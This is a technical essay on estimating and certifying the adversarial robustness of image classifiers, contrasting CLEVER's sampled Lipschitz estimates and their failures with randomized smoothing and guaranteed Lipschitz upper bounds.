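CLEVER, the method of Weng and colleagues, samples gradient norms instead. The dual norm of the gradient at a point measures the steepest slope there, so the method only has to search over points and no longer over directions. For an input x, a predicted class c and a rival class j, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Choose a norm p, a ball of radius R around x, a number of batches and a number of points per batch.
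2. Draw the points of each batch uniformly at random from the ball, and compute the dual norm of the gradient of g = f_c − f_j at each of them.
3. Keep only the largest value from each batch.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed maxima most probable.
5. Take the upper endpoint a of the fitted distribution as the Lipschitz constant. The score is the smaller of g(x)/a and R.

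This gives the score for one target class. The untargeted score is the smallest of these scores over all rival classes. The score is capped at R for the same reason as in the theorem.

The reverse Weibull distribution describes a quantity that cannot exceed some limit a. The probability that it is at most y is

G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a,

where b sets the spread and c the shape. The fit can put a above every value in the sample. It cannot put a below the largest one, because the model would then give that observation a probability of zero. The CLEVER score is therefore never larger than the score one would get from the largest sampled gradient norm alone, and is usually somewhat smaller.

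Weng and colleagues used 500 batches of 1,024 points and R = 5, or 512,000 gradients for each image and target. On a single graphics card, one batch took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet, the fastest of their ImageNet networks, and 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3, the slowest. A full run would take about 24 minutes for MobileNet and 74 minutes for Inception-v3. They found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave nearly the same score as 500.

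### What extreme value theory guarantees

The fit relies on the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem, which describes the maximum of n independent samples from the same distribution as n grows. If the maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges to a limiting distribution that is not concentrated on a single value, that distribution is Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull. Gradient norms in a ball are bounded for a Lipschitz function, which rules out the Fréchet family. Weng and colleagues choose the reverse Weibull family because it has a finite upper endpoint. Boundedness alone does not imply this choice, since the rescaled maxima of some bounded quantities converge to a Gumbel distribution.

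The theorem's condition fails for ReLU networks. Weng and colleagues prove in their appendix that a network with one hidden layer of U ReLUs and d inputs has at most C(U,0) + C(U,1) + … + C(U,d) linear pieces, where C(U,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the U units. With three units and two inputs, that is at most seven. The gradient is constant on each piece, so its norm takes only finitely many values, and the largest of them has some probability p > 0 of appearing in any one sample. A batch of n points contains it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which approaches 1 as n grows. Nearly all very large batches therefore have the same maximum, and no rescaling turns that into a reverse Weibull distribution. The same argument applies to deeper ReLU networks, which also have finitely many linear pieces. For all these networks, the reverse Weibull curve is at best a good description of the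 maxima at the batch size used.

Even where the condition holds, the theorem describes only the limit of large batches and doesn't give the batch size needed to come close to it. Suppose gradient norms vary smoothly between 0 and 1 in almost all of the ball but reach 10 in a region that fills one millionth of its volume. There is about a 60% chance that all 512,000 sampled points miss this region. The batch maxima then look like those of a function whose gradient norm never exceeds 1, and the fitted endpoint lands near 1. The resulting score is about ten times what the true constant would allow. Such misses are more likely in high-dimensional balls.

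Weng and colleagues checked the fit with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures how far the observed maxima depart from the fitted curve. For ten of their eleven networks, the test found no significant departure, at the 5% level, on at least 98% of the images. For the remaining network, the share was between 93.3% and 98.2%. An exact test would reject the fit on about 5% of the images even if every fit were perfect, so most of these shares are higher than expected. This is probably because the curve was fitted to the same maxima, which makes the standard test too lenient. Good agreement with the sampled maxima also provides no evidence about a region that no sample reached.

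One can also search for steep points instead of sampling points at random. Luo and colleagues used gradient-based optimisation to maximise the gradient norm of common activation functions. They had already proved the functions' Lipschitz constants, such as 1/4 for the sigmoid, and used the search only as a check. Like sampling, such a search gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

### Comparing CLEVER scores with attacks

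Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the sizes of the perturbations found by two attacks. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty that is zero once the class has changed. The iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM) takes many small steps, each using the sign of the loss gradient. Both attacks succeeded on every image, so every score could be compared with a distance from each attack.

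They tested four small networks on each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. One was a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with a single hidden layer, and another was a convolutional network (CNN). The other two added a defence to the CNN. One used defensive distillation, which trains a network on the class probabilities of an earlier one, and the other used bounded ReLUs, whose output has a maximum. They also tested three larger networks on ImageNet photographs. Each image had three target classes: the least likely class, a random class and the runner-up, which is usually the easiest to reach. The table gives average 2-norm results for the runner-up, over 500 images for each small network and 100 for each ImageNet network.

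| Network | CW attack distance | CLEVER score | Pairwise-slope estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 1.128 | 1.383 | 7.853 |
| MNIST, CNN | 1.504 | 0.987 | 7.921 |
| MNIST, distilled CNN | 1.542 | 1.330 | 9.646 |
| MNIST, bounded-ReLU CNN | 1.404 | 1.583 | 23.548 |
| CIFAR-10, MLP | 0.262 | 0.599 | 4.949 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 0.188 | 0.123 | 2.195 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled CNN | 0.296 | 0.220 | 3.083 |
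| CIFAR-10, bounded-ReLU CNN | 0.152 | 0.052 | 1.564 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.287 | 0.234 | not tested |
| ResNet-50 | 0.212 | 0.134 | not tested |
| MobileNet | 0.190 | 0.144 | not tested |

CLEVER is clearly better than the pairwise slopes, which are far above the attack distance in every row where they appear. Over all three kinds of target, the average CLEVER score is below the average CW distance in 28 of 33 comparisons. The exceptions are the two MLPs with the runner-up as target and the MNIST network with bounded ReLUs with every target. The average score exceeds the attack distance most for the CIFAR-10 MLP, where it is more than twice as large. In the infinity-norm, all average scores are below the CW distances, and only one is above the I-FGSM distance (0.014 against 0.013), also for the CIFAR-10 MLP with the runner-up as target.

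For this MLP, the score also barely reflects which target is easiest. The average CW distance falls from 1.123 for the least likely class to 0.673 for a random class and 0.262 for the runner-up. The corresponding scores are 0.620, 0.597 and 0.599.

Averages can also hide failures on single images. For Inception-v3, the average score is below the average CW distance with all three targets, but the score exceeds the CW 2-norm distance on 25% of the images with the least likely class as the target, 23% with random targets and 15% with the runner-up. For MobileNet and ResNet-50, the shares are between 0% and 4%. No image had a score above its I-FGSM distance on any of the three networks, but I-FGSM found much larger 2-norm perturbations than CW did, so that test was much easier to pass.

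If an image's score exceeds its attack distance, the score is not a lower bound on the robustness radius, since the radius cannot exceed the attack distance. If the average score over a set of images exceeds their average attack distance, at least one image's score must exceed its attack distance, so that score is not a lower bound either.

The comparison cannot confirm a score, because a score below the attack distance may still exceed the true radius. For example, the score could be 0.5 and the attack distance 0.6 while the true radius is 0.3. Counting the scores that exceed an attack distance therefore gives only a minimum for the number that exceed the true radius, and a stronger attack could reveal more.

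Weng and colleagues note that the Inception-v3 scores that were too high exceeded the attack distance by a fairly small amount. That makes the score more useful as a rough indication, but even a small excess invalidates a guarantee, and the excess over the true radius may be larger. They also take the small difference between most scores and CW distances as a sign that the CW attack is nearly optimal. This would follow if the scores were real lower bounds, but without that assurance, both the scores and the CW distances may exceed the true radius.

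Large differences are just as hard to interpret. With random targets, the average infinity-norm score for Inception-v3 is 0.002, while the I-FGSM attack needed a distortion of 0.012. Weng and colleagues suggest that a large difference may mean a better attack exists. It may also mean the Lipschitz bound is loose, so even its exact value would be far below the radius.

The score did better at comparing networks. Distillation raised the CIFAR-10 network's average 2-norm score for random targets from 0.146 to 0.307, and the CW distance rose from 0.372 to 0.624. Bounded ReLUs lowered both. Agreement with one attack is limited evidence, because gradient masking can raise both the score and the distance found by a gradient-based attack without making the network more robust.

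### Current uses

Researchers still use CLEVER mainly to compare models. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a survey of large vision models, lists it among robustness metrics and correctly describes it as an estimate of the lower bound. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports the CLEVER score for each class of network traffic as an average distance. A low average can suggest which classes deserve attention, but it is a poor guide to any single input, because a few large distances can raise the average even when many are small.

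*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) compares CLEVER with a new robustness measure and reports how much the CLEVER score varies across repeated sampling. Over five runs with 500 data points each, the score for a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10 was 5.09 with a reported variation of 0.0006. The largest variation for any network was 0.0105, on a score of 11.99. Random error is therefore hardly a concern when ranking models by their average scores. However, small variation does not show that the score is a valid lower bound, because runs that all miss the same steep region will agree closely on a radius that is too large.

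## Constructed counterexamples: why estimates overstate robustness

Attacks have shown that some CLEVER scores are too high, but they don't show why, because nobody knows the true radius or Lipschitz constant of a large network. We can calculate both for a constructed function. Such functions show that an estimate can be too high because the slope increases beyond the point where we measured it, because random samples miss the steep region, or because the gradients carry no information about nearby decisions.

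### Slopes that increase away from the input

For a classifier with two classes, consider the shortest path from the input to the decision boundary. Its length is the robustness radius r, and the gap falls from g(x) to zero along it, so g(x) equals r times the average rate of fall. Dividing by the dual norm of the gradient at the input gives

first-order estimate = r × (average rate of fall along the path) / ‖∇g(x)‖_q.

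The estimate is therefore too high exactly when this average rate exceeds the gradient norm at the input. In the one-coordinate example, the estimate is too high by a factor of 1.67/0.5, or about 3.3.

A first-order estimate can exceed the true radius by any factor. Suppose a linear classifier's two scores differ by g = 10 at the input, and the gradient of g has length 10. The radius in the 2-norm is then exactly 1. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that differ by tanh(g/2). This changes no decision, but the probabilities hardly vary near the input, where one of them is almost 1. Their difference is 0.9999 and its gradient has length 0.00091, which gives an estimate of about 1,100. Computing the estimate from the logits avoids this error, but it does not help if a layer inside the network flattens the function in the same way.

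### Steep regions that random samples miss

CLEVER samples gradients throughout a ball to find steeper slopes, but its fit can only extrapolate from the sampled norms. In a high-dimensional ball, those norms may not reflect a steep region.

To calculate how likely this is, give the one-coordinate classifier inputs with d coordinates, of which only x1 matters, and sample uniformly from the 2-norm ball of radius 1. The slope is 4 where x1 exceeds 0.4 and 0.5 elsewhere. The slice of the ball at x1 = t is itself a ball, with d − 1 dimensions and radius √(1 − t²), so the share of the volume with x1 above 0.4 is

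∫ from 0.4 to 1 of (1 − t²)^((d−1)/2) dt, divided by the same integral from −1 to 1.

| Number of coordinates d | Share of the ball with x1 above 0.4 | Expected number among 512,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 153,600 |
| 10 | 8.8% | about 45,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 70,000 | about 7 |
| 784 | 1 in 1.5 × 10³¹ | practically 0 |
| 3,072 | 1 in 10¹¹⁸ | practically 0 |

The share falls quickly because the squares of the coordinates sum to at most 1. With 784 coordinates, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, a typical coordinate has magnitude about 1/28, or 0.036. The largest x1 among all 512,000 samples is about 0.17.

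At d = 784, every sampled gradient therefore has norm 0.5, and all 500 batch maxima are the same. The fit cannot extrapolate from identical values, so the only reasonable estimate of the constant is 0.5. The ratio is then 2.0, which the cap at R = 1 reduces to a score of 1.0, but the true radius is 0.6. A simple attack exposes the error, because at the input the gradient points along x1, and any step longer than 0.6 in the opposite direction changes the class.

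At d = 100, a full run of 500 batches very probably includes a few points with slope 4, so the score is at most 0.25, which is safe. But with only 50 batches, there is a 48% chance that no sampled point has slope 4.

The result also depends on the size of the ball. With R = 5, the setting Weng and colleagues used, about 1.2% of the samples at d = 784 have x1 above 0.4, but almost none have x1 above 2, where the slope is 10. The estimated constant is therefore 4 instead of 10, but the score of 0.25 happens to be safe. With the 150,528 coordinates of an ImageNet input, the samples miss even the slope of 4, and the score is 2.0. The cap at R protects against steeper slopes outside the ball but not against those that the samples miss inside it.

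For the infinity-norm, the ball is a cube, and 30% of its points have x1 above 0.4 in any dimension. The problem returns if the gap depends on the average of all the coordinates instead of on x1. Raising every coordinate by 0.6 raises the average by 0.6, so the radius is still 0.6. But by Hoeffding's inequality, a random point in the 784-dimensional cube has less than a 1 in 10²⁷ chance of an average above 0.4.

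Taking more samples does not solve the problem in general. For any finite sample, one can make a function arbitrarily steep between the sampled points without changing its value or gradient at any of them. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that an incomplete sample allows only a lower confidence bound on the Lipschitz constant. Assumptions about the function can help, but the known guarantees weaken quickly with dimension. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) analyses slopes between pairs of n uniform samples and shows that the chance of missing the true constant by more than δ is at most 3 exp(−nκδ^(2d−1)), where κ depends on d. With δ = 0.1 and d = 784, this bound becomes useful only when n reaches about 10¹⁵⁶⁷/κ.

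These are worst cases, and sampling can work well on ordinary networks. Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, compared the largest sampled gradients with exact Lipschitz constants for small ReLU networks and found that 50,000 samples came close. They also improved on uniform sampling by drawing more points from regions where large gradients had appeared, while still testing little-explored regions. As they note, though, sampling always gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

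### Goodfellow's staircase

In the high-dimensional example, the attack succeeds because the gradient at the input points toward an adversarial example. Goodfellow constructed a classifier whose gradients are not useful to an attacker or to CLEVER. This is called gradient masking, where a model has adversarial examples near the input but its gradients are too small, noisy or misleading for a gradient-based attack to find them.

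The construction puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network g:

f(x) = g(h(x)), with h(x) = ceil(cx)/c.

The function h rounds each coordinate up to the next multiple of 1/c. With c = 255, this only reduces the input to 8-bit precision, so the network works as before and remains vulnerable. But h is flat everywhere except at its jumps, which have zero volume. Every sampled gradient of f is therefore zero, so CLEVER treats f as constant and the score rises to its cap.

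CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz functions, and a function with jumps is not Lipschitz, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep linear ramp that takes up a fraction δ of the step. The new function is Lipschitz, and the chance that any finite sample includes a point on a ramp approaches zero as δ does.

For images, the ramps must be extremely narrow. Goodfellow's illustration uses δ = 1/5, which gives a zero gradient at 80% of points in one dimension. With 784 coordinates, the chance that all of them lie on flat parts is about 1 in 10⁷⁶. The 512,000 samples of a full run contain about 400 million coordinates, so for a 99% chance that none of them lies on a ramp, δ would have to be about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹, which gives a slope of about 4 × 10¹⁰. The exact Lipschitz certificate would be almost zero, while the CLEVER score would be at its maximum.

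Ramps this narrow are also finer than the spacing between most 32-bit numbers, so on a computer they become jumps again. Goodfellow's other argument is that rounding makes every non-constant function on a computer change in jumps, so no real model strictly satisfies the theory behind CLEVER. Saturation is the more practical concern. If a sigmoid unit is so close to its limit that its slope rounds to zero, the gradient disappears even though a larger change to the input could still move the unit.

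*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports exact zeros of this kind in networks that recognise marks on ballot papers. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly follows the gradient while staying within an allowed distance of the input. For a ResNet-20, the gradient of the loss was exactly zero at the first step on all 500 marked and 500 unmarked bubbles tested. The paper traces the zeros to floating-point arithmetic in the softmax. With two classes and a large logit gap g, the other class's probability is about e^(−g), which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic once g exceeds about 104. The loss gradient that PGD follows is then zero, although the gap itself still has a normal gradient.

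Goodfellow's most serious criticism is that the method gives no warning of these failures. Someone who knows about the staircase can remove it and get a reasonable estimate, but anyone else gets a high score and cannot tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

### The reply from CLEVER's developers

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that these concerns can be "safely eliminated", because CLEVER always uses the logits and so is not affected by saturation in the softmax. Using the logits would avoid the zero gradients in the ballot study, but it would not solve the problem of saturated units inside the network.

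They also argue that if many points are sampled away from the input, some will probably lie outside a small region of masked gradients. That is reasonable if gradients are masked only near the input. But the staircase masks gradients everywhere, and in the high-dimensional example nearly all the sampled points lie far from the input, in directions that miss the steep region.

Their main remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had introduced for attacks. BPDA uses the true transformation h to compute the network's scores, but computes gradients as if h returned its input unchanged, because h(x) is close to x. For the staircase, this restores the gradients of the vulnerable network behind it.

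Weng and colleagues tested the remedy on a 121-layer DenseNet for ImageNet with two transformations that mask gradients. One reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression. With random target classes, the average 2-norm score was 0.356 without a transformation, 0.262 with bit reduction and 0.278 with JPEG. The scores for the other targets also fell. So the transformations did not produce the falsely high scores expected from Goodfellow's example.

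However, the substitute gradient leaves out part of the transformation's effect. Reducing 8 bits to 3 leaves a pixel value of 64 unchanged but turns 63 into 32, so a change of one brightness level at that threshold becomes a change of 32 levels. BPDA computes the gradient as if the change were still one level. The transformed network may therefore have a much smaller radius than the original, and the score does not reflect this.

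According to the reply, Goodfellow's concern also applies only to gradients estimated from small differences in output, whereas CLEVER computes gradients by backpropagation. This does not answer the staircase example, because the exact derivative of h is zero almost everywhere too.

For twice-differentiable networks, Weng and colleagues add a second-order score, based on the guarantee that a bound on curvature provides. If b is the gradient norm at the input and a is the largest norm in the ball of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, the guaranteed radius is

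r = (−b + √(b² + 2a g(x))) / a,

again capped at R. With the true a, this is a certificate, but CLEVER estimates a by sampling. On a CIFAR-10 network with random targets, the average score was 0.036, compared with 0.049 for the first-order version and 0.264 for the attack distance. With the runner-up as the target, the second-order score was the larger of the two on 82% of images.

The second-order score has the same weakness as the original. If we round off the kink at x1 = 0.4 in the high-dimensional example, all the curvature near it lies in a thin layer that the samples miss. The estimate of a is then zero, and as a approaches zero the formula approaches g(x)/b, which is the first-order estimate of 2.0.

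Both sides agree that someone who knows which layer masks the gradients can correct for it. But the reply gives no way to detect unsuspected masking, and none of its changes make the sampled maximum an upper bound. So Goodfellow's central claim, that an estimate of a bound is not a bound, still holds.

### Measuring gradient masking

Later researchers have tried to detect masking without knowing its cause. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tested several measures on CIFAR-10 networks. A network trained against the single-step attack FGSM with perturbations of 16/255 classified 88.5% of images correctly under that attack, but 0% under PGD. The two attacks' perturbations pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.07 (1 would mean the same direction). For a network trained against PGD at 8/255, the similarity was 0.72.

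This similarity and the similarity between successive PGD steps were Gomes's two best measures, but neither is conclusive on its own. An undefended ResNet-18 also had a similarity of only 0.06, although PGD broke it completely. Gomes adds that the values depend on the architecture, so one needs a robust network of the same type for comparison.

Masking can occur without small gradients. The loss gradient had an average length of 0.74 for the FGSM-trained network and 0.02 for the PGD-trained one. The FGSM-trained network's loss rose steeply near the image and then fell again, which misdirected the single-step attack. Such masking can defeat an attack without necessarily raising a CLEVER score.

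Other checks test whether the gradients are useful. *Keep It Real* (2025) replaced the gradient of a compression-based defence with random noise and found comparable results, which suggests that the original gradient had given the attacker very little information. *DRIFT* (2025) compared computed slopes with slopes measured from small changes to the input, found close agreement and concluded that its defence did not mask gradients. Such agreement shows that the gradients are locally accurate, but the high-dimensional example would also pass this test at its input, since its gradient there is correct. According to the literature review *Auto-ART* (2026), no single procedure yet detects masking in all settings.

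### Randomized smoothing: sampling with a guarantee

Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, list Lipschitz estimation by extreme value theory among methods with statistical guarantees, which they define as quantitative error bounds on the result. CLEVER uses this kind of estimation but gives no such bound. Randomized smoothing gives one because it samples to estimate an average instead of a maximum.

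The method replaces the original classifier with a smoothed one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define its prediction at x as the class that the original classifier returns most often when one adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Let p_A be the probability of that class under the noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. They prove that the smoothed prediction stays the same for every perturbation with a 2-norm below

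R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

This is another gap divided by a Lipschitz constant. Moving the input slightly shifts the cloud of noisy inputs slightly, so the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one and each class probability can change only gradually, however steep the original network is. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves that for any function with values between 0 and 1, applying Φ⁻¹ to its Gaussian average gives a function with Lipschitz constant at most 1 when σ = 1. For general σ, the limit is 1/σ. The gap between the two transformed probabilities therefore has Lipschitz constant at most 2/σ, and dividing the gap by 2/σ gives R.

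The denominator is known before sampling, so sampling only has to estimate the probabilities in the numerator. A steep region so small that the samples miss it can determine a maximum but hardly affects an average. The accuracy of the estimated probability also depends on the number of samples, not the number of coordinates.

Cohen and colleagues use 100 samples to guess the most common class and 100,000 new ones to calculate a lower confidence bound p on its probability. Since p_B is at most 1 − p, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p). The procedure abstains if p is at most 1/2. With their settings, it returns a false radius for a given input with probability at most 0.1%.

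Randomized smoothing works on the example where CLEVER fails. The original classifier changes its decision at x1 = 0.6, so under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 it returns the first class with probability Φ(0.6/0.25) = 0.992. The exact formula gives a radius of 0.25 × 2.4 = 0.6, and with 100,000 samples the certified radius is typically about 0.59. These numbers are the same whether the input has one coordinate or 784. Because the boundary is flat, the smoothed classifier has the same boundary and true radius as the original. When the boundary is curved, the two classifiers generally differ.

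The guarantee requires many evaluations of the network, and certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. The number of samples also limits the certified radius. Even if the network gives all 100,000 samples the same label, the radius is at most about 3.8σ, and ten times as many samples raise this limit to about 4.3σ. A larger σ also raises the limit but makes the noisy images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correct and robust within a 2-norm radius of 0.5, using a smoothed classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 67%.

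Estimating p_B separately can give a larger radius than using 1 − p, but it requires confidence bounds for several classes at once. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) shows that some earlier methods divided the permitted error probability incorrectly among these bounds, so the stated confidence did not hold. Dividing it by the number of classes is valid but makes the bounds loose when there are 1,000 classes. The paper's method groups the unlikely classes together, so it needs fewer bounds.

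A smoothing certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original network may have an adversarial example very close to the image, in a region so small that it hardly changes the smoothed classifier's vote. Certifying the original network from its margin still requires a proven upper bound on its Lipschitz constant.

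## Computing a guaranteed upper bound on the Lipschitz constant

The exact Lipschitz constant would give the largest certificate the theorem allows for a given ball, but computing it is infeasible for all but small networks. Most methods therefore compute a looser upper bound from the network's weights, saving time by ignoring some of what the weights imply.

### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

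A ReLU network's gradient depends only on which units are on. With n units there are up to 2^n on-off patterns, and the Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm among the patterns that some input produces. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing this constant is NP-hard, even for networks with two layers of weights.

The maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard, reduces to computing a network's Lipschitz constant. The problem is to divide the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. The corresponding network has one input per edge and one hidden ReLU per node. Each input enters the units at the two ends of its edge, one with weight 1 and the other with weight −1, and the output is the sum of all the units. If both units are on, the input's effects cancel, and if both are off, it has no effect. If only one is on, the gradient's entry for that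 input is 1 or −1. So the squared length of the gradient is the number of edges between "on" nodes and "off" nodes. If the graph is connected, each division of the nodes into two non-empty groups occurs at some input, so the squared Lipschitz constant equals the number of edges in the maximum cut.

For a triangle, the construction gives

f(x) = ReLU(x1 − x3) + ReLU(x2 − x1) + ReLU(x3 − x2).

At most two of a triangle's three edges can run between the groups, so the constant is √2, or about 1.41. Since we know the answer, this small network is a useful test for the faster methods.

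Jordan and Dimakis compute the exact constant of small ReLU networks by mixed-integer programming, with a binary variable for whether each unit is on or off. The solver can rule out many on/off patterns at once, but its running time grows exponentially in the worst case. Only units that can switch inside the ball need such a variable, so the constant is easier to compute on small balls. If no unit can switch, a single gradient gives the exact constant. Jordan and Dimakis also proved that even a good approximation is hard to compute in general.

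The number of patterns becomes a problem even in small networks. SeqLip, a method by Scaman and Virmaux, solves only part of the exact problem, maximising over the patterns of one layer at a time. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) ran it on random networks in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*. With 10 units per layer, or 1,024 patterns per layer, it took 0.5 to 2.7 seconds for networks of 5 to 25 layers. With 20 units per layer, or about a million patterns per layer, it exceeded the 10-minute limit even with five layers.

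### Multiplying the layers' constants

The product bound multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers, so it needs no search over patterns. If one function increases distances by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 2, together they increase them by at most 6. Luo and colleagues prove this rule for any p-norm. In the 2-norm, the constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the weight matrix can lengthen a vector. A ReLU layer has constant 1, so the product bound of a ReLU network is the product of its weight matrices' spectral norms. Power iteration, the usual way to compute a spectral norm, can return a value that is too small, which would invalidate the certificate.

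Other activation functions need their own constants. Luo and colleagues found that an earlier paper had used 1 for the sigmoid instead of 1/4. The resulting bound is still valid, but in a network with five sigmoid layers it is 4⁵ = 1,024 times larger than necessary.

Even with exact constants for every layer, the product can be far too large. Take two linear layers with the matrices diag(10, 1) and diag(1, 10). Each has a spectral norm of 10, so the product bound is 100. Together they multiply both coordinates by 10, so the true constant is 10. The bound would be reached only if both layers stretched the same direction most, but here the first layer stretches only the first coordinate and the second layer only the second. A ReLU between the layers changes neither the bound nor the true constant, because it has no effect on positive inputs.

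The excess compounds with depth. If we repeat this pair of layers five times, the true constant is 10⁵ and the product bound is 10¹⁰, so the certificate is 100,000 times smaller than it could be. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites published cases where the product bound was too loose by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰.

Orthogonal matrices avoid this excess. A square orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so its spectral norm is 1. A product of such matrices is also orthogonal, so the product bound of 1 is exact when the layers are linear. With ReLUs between the layers, the bound is still exact if every ReLU is active throughout a neighbourhood of some input.

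### Two cheap improvements

Part of the excess depends only on how the weights are scaled. For any positive λ, ReLU(λz) = λReLU(z), so one can divide all the weights into a unit by λ and multiply all the weights out of it by λ without changing the network's output. In the example, rescaling the first unit with λ = 10 turns the two matrices into diag(1, 1) and diag(10, 10), whose product bound is 10, the true constant. Rescaling can also increase the product bound, and Kuang and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent version with an arbitrarily large one.

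Kuang and colleagues used a standard optimiser to search for the best rescaling of the weights in a three-layer network with 100 units per layer, trained on MNIST. This lowered the product bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, a much more elaborate method based on semidefinite programming, reached 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. Rescaling achieved a little over half of ECLipsE's improvement in about a ninth of the time. Kuang and colleagues also derived the improved bound for other activation functions with slopes between −1 and 1, although rescaling the weights of such a network would generally change its output.

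The triangle network's hidden weight matrix has spectral norm √3 and its output weights have length √3, so the product bound is 3, and no rescaling lowers it. The bound is loose here because it ignores the direction in which a ReLU's output moves. It would still hold if some units' outputs fell as their inputs rose.

One can use this missing information by writing ReLU(z) as z/2 + |z|/2. The first part is linear, so its weight matrices can be multiplied together exactly, including any cancellation. The second part has a Lipschitz constant of only 1/2. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, use a method called LipLT that applies this idea to every layer and never gives a larger bound than the product. For one hidden layer with matrices W1 and W2, the bound is

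½‖W2 W1‖₂ + ½‖W2‖₂ ‖W1‖₂.

In the triangle network, the three hidden inputs always add up to zero, so the linear part vanishes and the bound is 1.5. For the two diagonal matrices with a ReLU in between, the bound is 5 + 50 = 55, much worse than the 10 obtained by rescaling.

Neither improvement accounts for the values that reach a unit. Kuang and colleagues give the example z = ReLU(−1000y) with y = ReLU(1000x). Since y is never negative, the second ReLU's input is never positive, so z is always zero. The true Lipschitz constant is 0, but the product bound is one million.

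### A local formula for one hidden layer

A bound for a single ball can use these values, because they vary less inside it. Hein and Andriushchenko derived a formula for networks with one hidden layer and perturbations measured in the 2-norm. Let u_r be the incoming weights of hidden unit r, and let a_r be its outgoing weight to the gap, which is its weight for the predicted class minus its weight for the rival. Leaving out biases, the squared length of the gap's gradient at a point y is

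Σ_r Σ_m a_r a_m ⟨u_r, u_m⟩ σ′(⟨u_r, y⟩) σ′(⟨u_m, y⟩),

where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. Within a ball of radius R around x, the input to unit r stays between ⟨u_r, x⟩ − R‖u_r‖₂ and ⟨u_r, x⟩ + R‖u_r‖₂. The formula requires that σ′ increases with its input, so the two ends of this range give the smallest and largest slopes. Hein and Andriushchenko use the largest slopes for pairs of units with a positive coefficient and the smallest for pairs with a negative one. The square root of the total is a valid Lipschitz constant for the ball.

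The formula loses accuracy because it can use a unit's largest slope in one pair and its smallest in another. In the triangle network at x = (3, 2, 0), the hidden inputs are 3, −1 and −2, and the true constant is 1.41 for every radius. The formula gives this value for radii below 0.71, where no unit can switch. Above 0.71 the second unit can switch, and the bound rises to 2. Above a radius of 1.41 the third can switch too, and the bound rises to √6, about 2.45.

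Hein and Andriushchenko tested the formula on networks with 1,024 hidden units and a smooth version of the ReLU. Because the bound grows with R, they could find the best radius by binary search. The table gives the ratio of the guarantee from the global constant to the guarantee from the local one, averaged over the test images.

| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0.69 | 0.22 |
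| Dropout | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Weight decay | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The global guarantee was smaller than the local one in every setting, but by widely varying amounts. On MNIST without regularisation, it was about two thirds of the local guarantee, a modest loss given that the global constant is computed only once. The loss was much larger on CIFAR-10 and with the cross-Lipschitz penalty, which makes the gaps flatter at the training images. The global constant in this table is a product bound for the gap itself, not a sum of bounds for two scores.

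The same approach would work for deeper networks in principle. But Hein and Andriushchenko explain that it would have to treat almost every path through the network separately, so the amount of computation grows rapidly with the number of layers.

### Bound propagation through many layers

Bound propagation passes ranges from one layer to the next, which avoids listing the paths. It first calculates a range for every unit's input over the whole ball. If the range is entirely positive, the ReLU is on throughout the ball and has slope 1. If it is entirely negative, the slope is 0. Otherwise the method allows any slope from 0 to 1. It then multiplies the weights and slopes through the layers to get a range for each entry of the gradient. The largest absolute values in these ranges give an upper bound on the gradient's norm.

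Fast-Lip, by Weng and colleagues, does this for ReLU networks. RecurJac, by Zhang and colleagues, computes the ranges recursively and also handles other activation functions.

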